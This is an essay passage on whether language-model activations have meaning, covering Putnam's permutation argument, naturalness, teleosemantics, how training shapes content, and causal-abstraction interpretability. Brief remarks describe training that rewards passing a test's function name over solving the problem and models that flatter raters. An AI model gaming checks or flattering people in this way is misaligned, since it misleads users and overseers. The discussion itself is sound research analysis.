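Putnam went further and chose a permutation for each possible world. Each sentence is then true in exactly the same worlds as before, although its words refer to different things. If a proposition is a set of possible worlds, as in Floridi and colleagues' framework, each sentence also expresses the same proposition as before.

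This is harmless for the cyclist, because "12 km away" is true in the same circumstances under a permuted interpretation of this kind as under the ordinary one. A map therefore refutes both or neither, so Putnam's argument doesn't help anyone defend "15 km away". But it is a problem for a researcher who has labelled one activation "Alder" and another "Birch". Even if she gets every output right in every imaginable circumstance, those facts may still give her no reason to say that the first activation is about Alder.

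### Are some relations more natural than others?

The obvious reply to both arguments is that the copied relation *R* and the shifted "is north of" are fakes, based only on a list that somebody made up to get the desired result. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to exclude such relations in *The Logical Structure of the World*, published in the same year as Newman's article. He restricted his structural descriptions to what he called founded relations, which correspond to something natural that people can experience, rather than to arbitrary lists of pairs. The restriction works if we can say what makes a relation founded, but Carnap proposed treating the notion as a basic concept of logic, which doesn't explain it.

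David Lewis developed a fuller version in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) and *Putnam's Paradox* (1984). He held that some properties are objectively more natural than others. Properties such as having a certain mass or electric charge are perfectly natural, and others are less natural the longer the definition they need in terms of these. On his view, the best interpretation of a language balances making much of what speakers believe come out true with assigning their words reasonably natural referents. Putnam's permuted interpretation does as well as the ordinary one on truth but far worse on naturalness, because its predicates apply to arbitrarily assembled lists of things.

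Putnam had already dismissed restrictions of this kind as "just more theory". Suppose Lewis adds the sentence "Our words refer to natural properties" to everything else he believes. The permutation reinterprets "refer" and "natural" along with all the other words. The new sentence is still true under the permuted interpretation, so adding it does not rule that interpretation out.

Lewis answered that this misunderstands the restriction, which requires the referents to be natural, not just that a sentence calling them natural come out true. Similarly, a fifteen-year-old can't satisfy a bar's over-eighteen rule by redefining "eighteen". Lewis's answer seems right to most people who think there are facts about naturalness. But it doesn't address Putnam's deeper complaint, that nobody can step outside language to see natural properties fixing what our words refer to. It shows only that a restriction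 can work even if nobody can describe it in words that resist reinterpretation.

A more practical difficulty for AI systems is that naturalness is good for excluding interpretations but unreliable for choosing among those that remain. It excludes the teapot, the Moon and the shifted villages. But it favours straight-line distance over road distance, because defining road distance requires saying what a road is. An activation that changes whenever someone builds a bridge, and that the assistant uses to estimate cycling times, would more plausibly represent road distance. Naturalness does even worse with colour. Surfaces that look the same to people can reflect light in quite different ways, so visual similarity is a poor candidate for a natural relation by the standards of physics, yet "violet" still means violet. Lewis could appeal to the other half of his account, what speakers say and believe,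 but then structure and naturalness would no longer fix meaning by themselves.

Armstrong's comparison of Linear A with a random string suggests a version of the restriction that needs less metaphysics. The key to the permuted interpretation must list every object and its substitute, whereas the key to the ordinary interpretation of "is north of" takes one line. This doesn't fully answer Putnam, because the length of a key depends partly on the language it's written in. But two researchers who agree on a language can compare key lengths and get the same result.

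### Relations that do work

Anders Søgaard, a computer scientist at the University of Copenhagen, thinks that language models escape Newman's objection. Coelho Mollo and Millière had warned that mappings between two sets of things are trivial to find. *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements* (Li, Karamolegkou and colleagues, 2023), on which Søgaard was the senior author, replies that this warning applies only to the claim that some relation or other exists. The paper argues that structural similarity can ground content if the system uses the distances in the model's vector space. It traces this idea back to Carnap, although what a relation does for a system differs from whether people can experience it.

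In their own experiment, they compared language models with the brain, using scans of eight people reading *Harry Potter* and nineteen people listening to stories. They computed a vector of brain activity for each word and aligned these vectors with a language model's vectors for the same words, using some of the words to find the best alignment and the rest to test it. In the best cases, the correct word was among the ten nearest candidates about a quarter of the time. The *Harry Potter* vocabulary had 1,291 words, so random guessing would succeed less than 1% of the time, and fastText succeeded about 6% of the time. Larger models did better than smaller ones.

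Li and colleagues are right that this match isn't trivial, because they specified the relation on both sides (which vectors are nearest neighbours) and the result could have come out differently. That answers Newman on the existence of a match, but it doesn't settle what the vectors mean. The model's vector for "Potter" matches a pattern of blood flow in readers' brains, but nobody would conclude that the vector is *about* blood flow. If it is about a boy wizard, something other than this match must make it so. Li and colleagues suggest that the similarities extend by transitivity to other languages and to computer vision models, which might help connect words with things people see. But a chain of similarities still doesn't determine which of its links a state is about.

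The claim that the system uses relations is more promising, but comparing two geometries doesn't test it. Gurnee and Tegmark came closer to a test by holding a single neuron in Llama-2 at different levels of activity while the model completed prompts stating that a work "was written in 19". In every case, they could change the predicted decade. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, points out that a structural account requires more than an effect of one activation. The *relations between* activations must affect the processing, because relations are what supposedly mirror the world.

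### When the text itself mirrors the world

Williams describes two ways to explain a match between a network's states and the world without concluding that the states represent the world. Both apply even if the network uses the relations among its states.

The match may be a coincidence. Distances among patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match distances among asteroids in a remote galaxy, but the asteroids would not help explain how the frog catches flies. Coincidence is unlikely for colours and places, because the colour correlation disappeared when Abdou and colleagues shuffled the colours, and Gurnee and Tegmark's probes worked on thousands of names that weren't used to train them.

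The other explanation, which is harder to dismiss, is that the states match the statistics of text, which in turn match the world. A model could place "turquoise" close to "navy" because people use the two words in similar sentences. People do this because the colours look alike, so the model's vectors would resemble colour space even if the model relied only on patterns of words.

Karkada and colleagues worked out how this can happen. They found that, after allowing for how common each word is, how often two months appear near each other in text depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year, so March and April go together about as readily as September and October. They proved that when word vectors are learned from statistics with this symmetry, their largest components are waves. If *m* is the number of the month, the first two components are proportional to cos(2π*m*/12) and sin(2π*m*/12),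 which place the twelve months around a circle. For historical years, which don't repeat, the same reasoning gives an open curve. For American states, a model in which co-occurrence depends only on the distance between two states predicts broad patterns like those inside real language models.

They also removed from the Wikipedia statistics every co-occurrence of one month with another. The circle still appeared, with the months in the right order, because thousands of other words carry traces of the seasons. For example, "ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. The circle's match with the calendar is therefore not accidental, and a model can learn it from text alone.

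Barenholtz measured how much of the geography ordinary word statistics can supply. He replaced Llama-2's activations with fixed word vectors, averaged over the words in each place's name, and they reached an *R*² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates. Some of the clues are easy to recognize, since names of eastern places have vectors closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while western ones are closer to "ucla" and "purdue". The figure rose to 0.79 when he used vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which distinguish places that share a name. Llama-2 reached about 0.90 on the same places. For years of death, the scores of the article vectors and Llama-2 were statistically indistinguishable.

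This comparison gives the article vectors an advantage, because each one is already tied to a particular place or person, whereas Llama-2 has to identify it from the name. Llama-2 also located places more precisely, with a typical error of about 760 km, compared with 2,450 km for the article vectors. Barenholtz concludes that a successful probe can't distinguish an internal model of the world from a rich record of which words go together. He leaves open whether language models have such a model.

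States that mirror the text also mirror the world wherever the text does, however they came to do so, but patterns in text can differ from those in the world. Williams suggests, for example, that "Australia" probably appears with "Sydney" more often than with Canberra, its capital. A state that tracked the text would pair Australia with Sydney, while one that tracked the world's capitals would pair it with Canberra. Because most countries' capitals are also their most-mentioned cities, both kinds of state would produce nearly the same overall match. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to know which correspondence the network exploits, meaning which one its processing uses and which one explains its success.

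## Can training and use settle what an AI's states represent?

A subway map is about the subway partly because passengers use it to reach their stations. Its dots may also match the order of the beads on a necklace, but the passengers' success doesn't depend on the necklace. Many philosophers think that a structural correspondence likewise gives meaning to states inside an animal or a machine only if the system uses it to succeed at some task. Newman's made-up relations fail this requirement, because a relation that somebody invents afterwards to fit the states can't explain why the system succeeded.

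Williams takes two conditions for exploitation from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. The first, causal sensitivity, requires the system's processing to respond to the relation among its internal states. If neurons differ slightly in colour, someone could match their shades to the heights of nearby hills. But the shades wouldn't represent the hills, because nothing in the brain responds to a neuron's colour. The second, success relevance, requires the system's success at its task to depend on how well the internal relation matches the relation outside.

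The usual example is the rat. Cells in its hippocampus, a part of the brain, become active in particular places, and cells for neighbouring places strongly excite one another. According to several models of how rats plan routes, the brain runs through these connections in advance to find a short path to a goal. If these models are right, the rat meets both conditions, because changing the connections would change its path, and a poor match between the connections and the layout would send it the wrong way.

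### Turning countries into capitals

In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov and colleagues (2013) represented words as vectors, subtracted "France" from "Paris", added "Italy", and got a result close to "Rome". This is a structural correspondence, because the difference between the vectors for a country and its capital is roughly the same for different countries. But the researchers did the arithmetic themselves, so their result doesn't show that any system uses the correspondence.

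*Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) reports similar arithmetic inside working language models. One prompt gave Paris as the capital of France and asked for the capital of Poland. Partway through the computation, the leading candidate for the next word was "Poland". Certain layers then added a vector that changed the leading candidate to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector on other prompts, it tended to change "China" to "Beijing" and "Somalia" to "Mogadishu".

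The right capital often moved up the model's ranking of possible next words without reaching the top. Adding the vector had no real effect in about 37% of the in-domain capital-city cases and about 20% of the out-of-domain cases, where nothing in the prompt hinted at capitals. Similar vectors for the past tense of verbs failed about a fifth of the time, and those for capitalizing words only 4–5% of the time. Merullo and colleagues suspect that the model only weakly associated some countries with their capitals because people seldom write about those countries. In one error, the model gave Vienna as the capital of Armenia.

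Todd and colleagues (2023) got a similar effect in ordinary sentences in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. When they added a country-to-capital vector to GPT-J, an early open model, it continued "A couple years ago I visited Belarus, and I was in" with "Minsk". Another continuation correctly named Rome as Italy's capital but then called it the largest city in the world.

These results are evidence of causal sensitivity for one relation in small, old models. Williams suggests, as a speculative extension, that a model measures the step from France to Paris and then applies it to Poland, but the results don't show this. They also don't settle success relevance, because the vector might match either the world's capitals or what people write about them.

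To tell whether a model tracks the facts or only what people write about them, a researcher needs a case where most writers are wrong. Williams's example of Australia and Sydney doesn't provide one, because people who write "the capital of Australia is" mostly continue with "Canberra". A model that tracked only what people write after each phrase would therefore still get the capital right.

### The octopus and the Polish capital

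In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text can't learn what the text means. They imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself. Its replies about coconuts may sound sensible, but Bender and Koller concluded that it has no way of connecting the word "coconut" with coconuts.

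Bender and Koller also expected the octopus to fail when the islander, chased by a bear, asked how to make a weapon out of sticks. Current language models can give passable advice on this, having trained on far more text than two islanders could exchange. But their main point doesn't depend on that prediction, because good advice about bears could still come from patterns among words.

The octopus example raises a problem for Williams about what the system's task is. A correspondence can explain success only at something the system does, and a text-only model just turns text into more text. Its success depends on the facts if its task is to answer questions about the world, but on what people write if its task is to predict what a person would write next.

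Williams separates the two with an imaginary case. Poland officially moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, few people hear about it, and nobody retrains the model. When someone asks the model for the capital of Poland, it still answers "Warsaw". That answer is now wrong about the world but still correct as a prediction of text, because most people still write "Warsaw".

A model whose only task is prediction might still use accurate information about capitals to make its predictions. To continue an essay by a schoolchild who is bad at geography, it could start from the real capital and then change it to a likely mistake. Or it could rely entirely on which words tend to appear together. Williams proposes an experiment to distinguish these possibilities. Researchers would adjust a layer's geometry to match the real relation between countries and capitals more closely, and separately adjust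 it to match the word statistics more closely. They would then compare how much each change improved performance.

Williams describes a 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues that does part of this. In two models trained only to predict text, they pushed the activations for cities away from the values that a probe associated with the correct coordinates, and the models became much worse at naming each city's country. Pushing the activations towards the correct values helped only slightly. Williams objects that Chen and colleagues scored the answers against real geography, whereas success for these models should mean predicting probable text. They also didn't try the rival adjustment based on word statistics.

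### Reading the task off the history

Shea determines a system's task by looking at why its behaviour persisted, without relying on anyone's description of the task. This approach belongs to teleosemantics, a family of theories that Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske developed in the 1980s. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Animals still have hearts because pumping helped their ancestors survive, so pumping, rather than thumping, is the heart's function. Similarly, a state represents something if states of its kind persisted because they carried information about that thing.

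Such a state can be wrong, just as a heart can fail to pump. Correlation alone doesn't allow for mistakes. If a state sometimes occurs when there is no fly, that only makes its correlation with flies imperfect.

Millikan based her account of representation mainly on natural selection. Dretske gave learning a larger role, since training can make an internal state control a movement because of what that state indicates. Shea accepts both natural selection and learning, along with behaviour that helps an individual system persist. Of these, learning from feedback matters most for neural networks.

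The usual example for Shea's theory is the frog, which snaps at small black specks flying past. Most such specks in its ancestors' ponds were flies, and frogs that caught flies were more likely to survive. The theory therefore counts catching a fly, or something nutritious, as the frog's task. A frog that swallows a lead pellet has made a mistake, even though its eyes responded to the pellet exactly as they respond to a fly.

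But "fly" and "something nutritious" are different contents, and the frog's history doesn't obviously favour either, because the flies its ancestors ate were nutritious. Millikan chose frog food. Karen Neander, another defender of teleosemantics, held that the frog's visual cells represent something small, dark and moving, because that is what they respond to. On her account, the cells represent the pellet correctly, and things go wrong only when the frog eats it. Coelho Mollo and Millière think philosophers worry too much about finding one determinate content, since the point of assigning contents is to explain behaviour. A bounded pluralist can also accept more than one of these contents, but the frog's history still excludes many others, such as distances among asteroids, because representing those never helped a frog eat.

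Some AI alignment researchers use a broader formula, in which a symbol means whatever some process optimized it to reflect accurately. A city and its map each carry information about the other, but under this formula the map is about the city and not the reverse, because the mapmaker changed the map to fit the streets. But if a symbol's meaning depends on what a mapmaker had in mind, the meaning of the mapmaker's thoughts still needs explaining. Defenders answer that some optimization, including natural selection, needs no mind.

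### What does each kind of training reward?

In next-token training, the penalty for each prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose a document continues "the capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw". A model that gave "Warsaw" a probability of 0.5 gets a penalty of about 0.69, and one that gave it 0.9 gets about 0.11. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków but the document didn't change, both penalties would stay the same. Williams concludes that this training gives a model the task of predicting probable text.

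Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that predicting tokens is the model's immediate function, but argue that training can sometimes give its states a further function of tracking the world. Each situation can be described in many ways, so a model can save parameters by keeping track of the situation instead of memorizing the descriptions. Their main evidence is Othello-GPT, a small network that other researchers trained only to predict moves in transcripts of the board game Othello. Its activations encoded whether each square was empty, held one of the current player's pieces, or held one of the opponent's. When researchers edited the activations so that an opponent's piece was encoded as the current player's, the predicted moves changed to suit the altered board.

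Othello is a convenient case because the list of moves completely determines the board. A state that tracks the board therefore also tracks a property of the transcript, and no transcript of legal moves could show that the model was right about one and wrong about the other. Documents don't determine a country's capital in this way, because Poland could move its capital while the documents stayed the same. Coelho Mollo and Millière make the argument only tentatively, and mainly for restricted domains such as games.

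Coelho Mollo and Millière rely more on human feedback. In the usual method, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and training adjusts the language model to produce answers that the second network scores highly. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a simple version in which people judge answers only by their factual accuracy. States that help the model answer truthfully then persist because they carry information about the world. These states can represent the world even if the model makes many mistakes, because what they represent depends on what training selected them to do.

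The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that it would be odd if such a small part of training made the difference between having meaning and lacking it, since models are already impressive without that part. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that whether a system's states have content doesn't depend on how impressive the system is, and that even simple animals have states with content. This is a good reply, but it doesn't deal with states that existed before feedback. If a model could already name a country's capital correctly, feedback may hardly change the state responsible. To say that feedback selected this state, Coelho Mollo and Millière need evidence that training would have preserved it against changes that made the answers worse.

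The people giving feedback can also be wrong. In the Kraków case, a rater who missed the news would reward "Warsaw", while one who looked up the current capital would reward "Kraków". Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, argues that this dependence on raters is an important difference between a language model and the frog. A frog whose eyes mislead it goes hungry, whatever anyone thinks of its performance. A language model's training is connected to the world through human raters, who are already connected to it themselves.

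Developers also use reinforcement learning on checkable answers, where the score comes from a program rather than from a person or a model of a person's preferences. If the task is to multiply 17 by 24, the program rewards only 408, so training could select states that carry information about the product. If the task is to write code, the program can run the code and reward it for passing tests. The reward then depends on what the code does rather than on a rater's opinion, which answers part of Cojocariu's objection.

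But an automatic check ties the AI's states only to what the program checks. If the tests require a function called "get_annotation", as one SWE-bench test did, training will reward choosing that name and not just solving the user's problem. And if the program checks capitals against a stored list, then even if Poland changed its capital, it would keep rewarding "Warsaw" until someone updated the list. An automatic check connects training to the present world only if it measures the thing in question or uses something that does.

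Robots can get such a connection by acting. One example in Coelho Mollo and Millière's recent blog post is Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language and movements. Some of its states persist because they help it choose actions that succeed. But having a body isn't enough. In SayCan, an earlier system, a language model broke instructions into steps for a robot, but nobody trained the language model on whether the robot succeeded. By their account, the robot added nothing to what the language model's states were about.

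Cojocariu would still deny that any of these systems is grounded, because he thinks grounding requires experience. A child meets cats before learning the word "cat", and Cojocariu thinks text can't replace that experience. He concludes that no test of a system's language can distinguish grounding from great skill with words. That may be true, but Coelho Mollo and Millière argue from how training shaped the model's states rather than from how well it writes.

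### Where do the words come from?

Another group of theories starts from words instead of states. Externalists hold that what a word refers to can depend on things outside the speaker's head, such as how other people have used it. Saul Kripke made this idea famous with his account of names, in which somebody introduces a name for a person or place, others pick it up, and later speakers refer to the same thing even if they know almost nothing about it. Rhee describes how Mandelkern and Linzen, and later Koch, applied this idea to language models. On this view, the strings in a model's training data have histories of use, and the model can continue the history of "Warsaw" when it uses the word.

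On this view, the octopus's messages about coconuts may refer to coconuts, because the octopus learned the word from people who were talking about them. Putnam's permuted interpretations also lose much of their appeal. An interpretation that makes "Alder" refer to Birch gets every sentence's truth value right, but people didn't introduce the name for Birch or pass it on as Birch's name. A follower of Putnam could still ask what fixes the meaning of "introduce" and "pass on", as Putnam did about Lewis's "natural".

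*Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) develops an externalist theory for AI systems more generally. Its main example is SmartCredit, a fictional neural network that gives a woman called Lucie a credit score of 550, so her bank refuses her a mortgage. She asks what makes this number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her the network's ten layers of 128 neurons and about 150,000 connections, but she can't find the answer in the arithmetic. With a different training set, the same starting network could have learned to assess political affiliation instead.

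Cappelen and Dever look to an AI system's causal history to determine what its states represent. They think existing externalist theories depend too much on peculiarities of human beings, so they propose a more abstract version that AI systems could satisfy. Their guiding principle is interpreter-centric knowledge-maximization, which favours the assignment of content that lets interpreters learn the most.

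SmartCredit's history leaves room for disagreement about what the 550 represents. Its developers trained it on millions of old cases and rewarded it for matching human assessors' scores. The number could be about how likely Lucie is to repay a loan or about the score an assessor would have given her. Suppose the assessors were unfair to renters, and Lucie is a renter who would certainly repay. Then 550 is a bad assessment of her creditworthiness but a good prediction of an assessor's score. Cappelen and Dever's principle might favour creditworthiness because that is what the bank wants to learn about. But if the bank can learn more from SmartCredit about the old assessors than about borrowers, the principle might favour the assessors' scores.

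Externalism works better for the Kraków case. "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" becomes false when the capital moves, because the words keep their public meanings. The sentence can be false even if no state inside the model is about Poland. Similarly, a recorded announcement on a train can name the wrong station even if the equipment plays it as designed. A user can therefore have good reason to call an answer false while a researcher is still unsure what the states behind it represent.

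Rhee adds that a chain of past uses doesn't explain how a model handles a name, such as how it distinguishes Paris in France from Paris in Texas. That explanation has to come from the model's processing.

### A model with no history

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by chance, creating an exact copy of him. The copy, known as Swampman, behaves just as he would but has never learned anything. Theories that say a state's history determines what it represents imply that Swampman's states at first represent nothing.

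Coelho Mollo and Millière give a version for language models, in which a newly initialized network happens to get exactly the same parameters as a fully trained model. It gives the same answers, and every intervention has the same effect in both. They accept that the untrained network's internal states have no content, because no process selected them for anything. Training it would soon begin to give its states functions.

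They also consider a network trained only to predict the next token that ends up, by coincidence, with the same parameters as a model also trained on human feedback. They hold that the network's states have only the content that predicting text gave them. On this view, two models can have identical parameters, yet some states have content in one model and not in the other.

The two models will do the same thing, so this sounds absurd to anyone who wants content to help predict behavior. It sounds less absurd if content sets a standard for mistakes. Suppose both models answer "Vienna" when asked for the capital of Armenia. In the trained model, a state that feedback selected for tracking capitals has failed to perform its function. No state in the accidental copy has failed in this way, because none was selected for a function. The user can still call both answers false, because she reads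 them as English.

Accidental copies of this kind will never turn up in practice, but the example shows that if content depends on history, nobody can determine it from the parameters alone. An auditor also needs to know how the developers trained the model. Training records are checkable structure for people who have them, but outside researchers usually don't.

### When the world changes after training

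Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, argues that even a successful theory of grounding would leave open whether a system can find out that it is now wrong. A system can have states about something without any way to detect such an error. If Poland changed its capital after developers had fixed a text-only model's parameters, the change could not affect the model's answer. The model may still benefit from corrections that people made before its training, which Reynolds calls derivative answerability. Live answerability requires some way for a new discrepancy to affect the output.

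His example is the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". A laboratory can produce it with a calibrated instrument and correct it if later checks give a different result. A text-only model can produce the same sentence because such figures are common in similar documents. The sentence is true in the same circumstances in both cases, but only the laboratory has a current measurement that could expose a mistake.

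Search and other tools can give a language model live routes. A model that looks up Poland's capital can learn that it isn't Kraków, and one that runs its code can see an error message and fix the code. Reynolds predicts that such additions will help with some tasks more than others. Retrieval should help most where the model lacks access to a record, while feedback based on people's preferences should improve conversation before it makes the model's claims more answerable to the facts. If every addition helped equally with every task, that would count against his theory.

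Reynolds says his argument isn't meant to refute Coelho Mollo and Millière, and it doesn't. He also mentions that Ruyant (2026) goes further against their view and concludes that language models represent what it would be appropriate to write, not the world. The Kraków case makes this conclusion plausible for a model that has only learned to predict text. The conclusion is harder to defend for a system that searches for the current capital and changes its answer to match what it finds, unless "appropriate" already includes being true.

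Tools also make it less clear which system the content belongs to. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask in their blog post whether it belongs to the language model, one of its components or the whole system of model, memory and tools. A search tool can correct the answer about Poland while the model's parameters still make "Warsaw" the likelier answer. The whole system then represents the capital correctly even if a state inside the model does not.

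### Who decides what the task was?

Teleosemantics makes a system's task depend on its history, but somebody still has to describe that history. Williams hopes to identify the task without relying on human interpretation. He contrasts his approach with that of the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, who stipulates a task and then tests which internal information the model uses to perform it. Stipulating the task is convenient for an experiment, but it makes what the model's states represent depend partly on the experimenter.

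We could try to identify a model's task by asking what would have changed its training. If Poland had moved its capital before training began but every document had stayed the same, next-token training would have gone exactly as it did, so this test supports describing the task as predicting text. For training on human feedback, the test has the awkward result that the model's task would be pleasing the raters, because that training wouldn't have changed either if the capital had moved and every rating had stayed the same.

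We could relax the test and let the move have its usual effects. Eventually, raters would hear about Kraków and change their ratings, and people would write about it, so feedback and next-token training would both depend on the world. Under the strict test, neither does. Williams wants to treat the two kinds of training differently, but neither version of the test separates them.

Raters respond to the model's own answers, while the people who wrote its training documents never saw them. This makes feedback more like the frog's food, which depended on what the frog did. The difference gives some support to Williams's distinction, but the ratings are still part of the causal chain. A developer investigating why a model flatters people has good reason to describe its task as earning approval, while someone investigating why it knows so many capitals may have better reason to describe the task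 in terms of geography.

So a person's purpose can influence which part of a real causal history she uses to describe a state's function, but she can't simply choose the function. Her description has to mention something that affected which states training kept. The capital of Poland can meet this requirement through its effects on ratings, but a distant asteroid can't.

The same holds for the invented assistant that estimates cycling times. Suppose its developers rewarded it for matching the recorded times of real rides, all in open country where roads are about a third longer than the straight line. The assistant would have earned nearly the same rewards whether its state tracked road distance or straight-line distance, as long as later processing added the extra third in the second case. Now a cyclist asks about a village across an estuary, 1 km away in a straight line but 30 km by road.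 At 15 km/h, the ride takes two hours, but the assistant says it will take about five minutes.

We could follow Millikan and say that the state had the function of tracking road distance and failed to do so, or follow Neander and say that it correctly represented straight-line distance and the error arose in later processing. The five-minute estimate is wrong on either account, and the developers can fix it by adding rides around estuaries to the training data. If training then makes the state track road distance where the two distances differ, the straight-line account will no longer fit.

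## Do causal tests single out one correct account of a network?

An auditor who can't see the training records can still guess which algorithm the finished network runs and test that guess with interventions. Anyone with a copy of the network can repeat the test. If only one algorithm could pass, a monist could work out what the activations mean without knowing their history.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the evidence would allow only one value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) applied the term to explanations of neural networks. They found that the usual tests almost always left more than one explanation for the small networks they studied.

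### Swapping values between inputs

More than one algorithm can compute the logical operation XOR, for example. XOR takes two inputs, *A* and *B*, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. One algorithm for it is (*A* or *B*) and not (*A* and *B*). Its intermediate steps are OR, which is 1 if at least one input is 1, and NAND, which is 1 unless both are. Another algorithm is (*A* and not *B*) or (*B* and not *A*). We can call this the one-sided algorithm, because its steps are "only *A*" and "only *B*".

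| *A* | *B* | OR | NAND | only *A* | only *B* | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both algorithms give the right answer for all four inputs, so a network's outputs can't show which one it runs. To find out, a researcher matches each step of an algorithm with a part of the network, such as a neuron. She picks two inputs, the base and the source. She runs the network on the source and records the value of the neuron matched with, say, NAND. Then she runs the network on the base, but replaces that neuron's value with the recorded one and lets the computation continue. She makes the same replacement in the algorithm and compares the two outputs.

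Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps in which the outputs agree. If they agree for every swap, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, which means interventions on matched parts of the two have matching effects.

Suppose the base is (1, 1) and the source is (0, 0). XOR is 0 for both, but NAND is 0 for the base and 1 for the source. After the swap, OR and NAND are both 1, so the algorithm outputs 1. If the neuron computes NAND, the network's output should also change from 0 to 1. If the neuron computes "only *A*", the swap will change nothing, because the neuron's value is 0 for both inputs.

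Even so, both algorithms can pass causal tests on the same network. For example, a network could have five hidden neurons, each either on or off. The first layer has three neurons, which compute OR, compute NAND and copy *A*. The second layer has an "only *A*" neuron, which is on if all three first-layer neurons are on, and an "only *B*" neuron, which is on if OR and NAND are on but the copy of *A* is off. The output is 1 if either second-layer neuron is on.

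Matching the OR–NAND algorithm with the first layer gives a perfect score. Whenever OR and NAND are both on, one of the second-layer neurons comes on, and the copy of *A* only determines which. Matching the one-sided algorithm with the second layer also gives a perfect score. Both algorithms match because the network computes OR and NAND and then uses them to compute the one-sided steps. The two accounts conflict only if each is supposed to be complete.

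A middling score can be weak evidence for a match. If the researcher wrongly matches "only *A*" with the copy of *A*, the network and the one-sided algorithm still agree on 11 of the 16 possible swaps, or 69%, even though swapping the copy's value never changes this network's output.

### Counting explanations of XOR

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough to search exhaustively, and they tried both ways researchers usually look for explanations.

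Some researchers find a circuit first and interpret it afterwards. Méloux and colleagues tested every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they then looked for ways to assign every neuron a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistent with the neuron's activations and the gates before it. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all. This was an undercount, because they didn't consider gates spread over several neurons.

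Other researchers start with an algorithm and search the network for places where it fits. Méloux and colleagues did this for just two XOR algorithms and found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

The 159 mappings are better evidence about causal tests than the 45,543 interpretations, which only had to fit a circuit's activations as it ran normally. Swapping values between inputs might have ruled out many of those interpretations.

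Differences in people's purposes can't account for these numbers, because Méloux and colleagues fixed both the goal, which was to explain how one network produced its outputs, and the method of simplification. They counted two explanations as incompatible if the explanations proposed different algorithms or placed the same algorithm in different parts of the network. This rather broad definition would count the two accounts of the five-neuron network as incompatible, although both are true of it. Some of the 159 mappings may be compatible in the same way, so there may be fewer real disagreements than counted. Disagreements about location still matter to a developer who wants to know which neurons to edit.

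They repeated the experiment with many networks trained on XOR and other simple logic gates. As the width of the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the method that starts with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the method that starts with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Preferring simpler explanations didn't single one out either.

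The counts fell when a network had to learn several gates at once, perhaps because it had less spare capacity. Language models learn many tasks, so their counts might also be lower. But the decline was statistically significant only up to four tasks, and all these networks had just three neurons per layer.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They couldn't search all of it, so they searched only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers can be combined with each of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209 valid circuits, or none if the earlier layers have none.

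### What if the mapping can be anything?

Méloux and colleagues matched steps with individual neurons or sets of neurons. In a larger network, a step may depend on a combination of many activations. For example, a step might depend only on the sum of two neurons' activations. Researchers therefore often train a map that recombines the activations before making the swaps. A linear map uses only weighted sums, while a non-linear map can be as complicated as another neural network.

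Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as strings of text can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some pattern of activations that would produce it.
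- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network already solves the task.

The conditions suggest why the theorem holds. Because every input produces different activations, a complicated enough map can identify the input and calculate the algorithm's steps from it. After a swap, the map can convert the new values into activations that produce the output the algorithm requires, because such activations always exist. The map itself carries out the algorithm, so a perfect score gives no evidence about how the network solves the task.

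Sutter and colleagues think the conditions are mostly realistic, though they acknowledge exceptions to the second and third. The theorem covers only algorithms whose normal outputs match the network's, so it doesn't imply that an XOR network does addition. But if a network meets the conditions, no one can use unrestricted maps to choose between the OR–NAND and one-sided algorithms.

In practice, the maps can get high scores even on networks that don't solve the task. In one test, a network must tell whether two pairs of items are alike, meaning that the items match in both pairs or in neither. Non-linear maps reached more than 80% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained networks. Another test uses sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Here, maps scored 100% on untrained language models from the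 Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. An untrained model's parameters are random, so the map supplied the solution, as the key supplied the content of Armstrong's random string.

The maps failed when Sutter and colleagues trained them on one set of names and tested them on another, as we would expect if the maps had partly memorized the names. Researchers can use this kind of test to catch bad maps.

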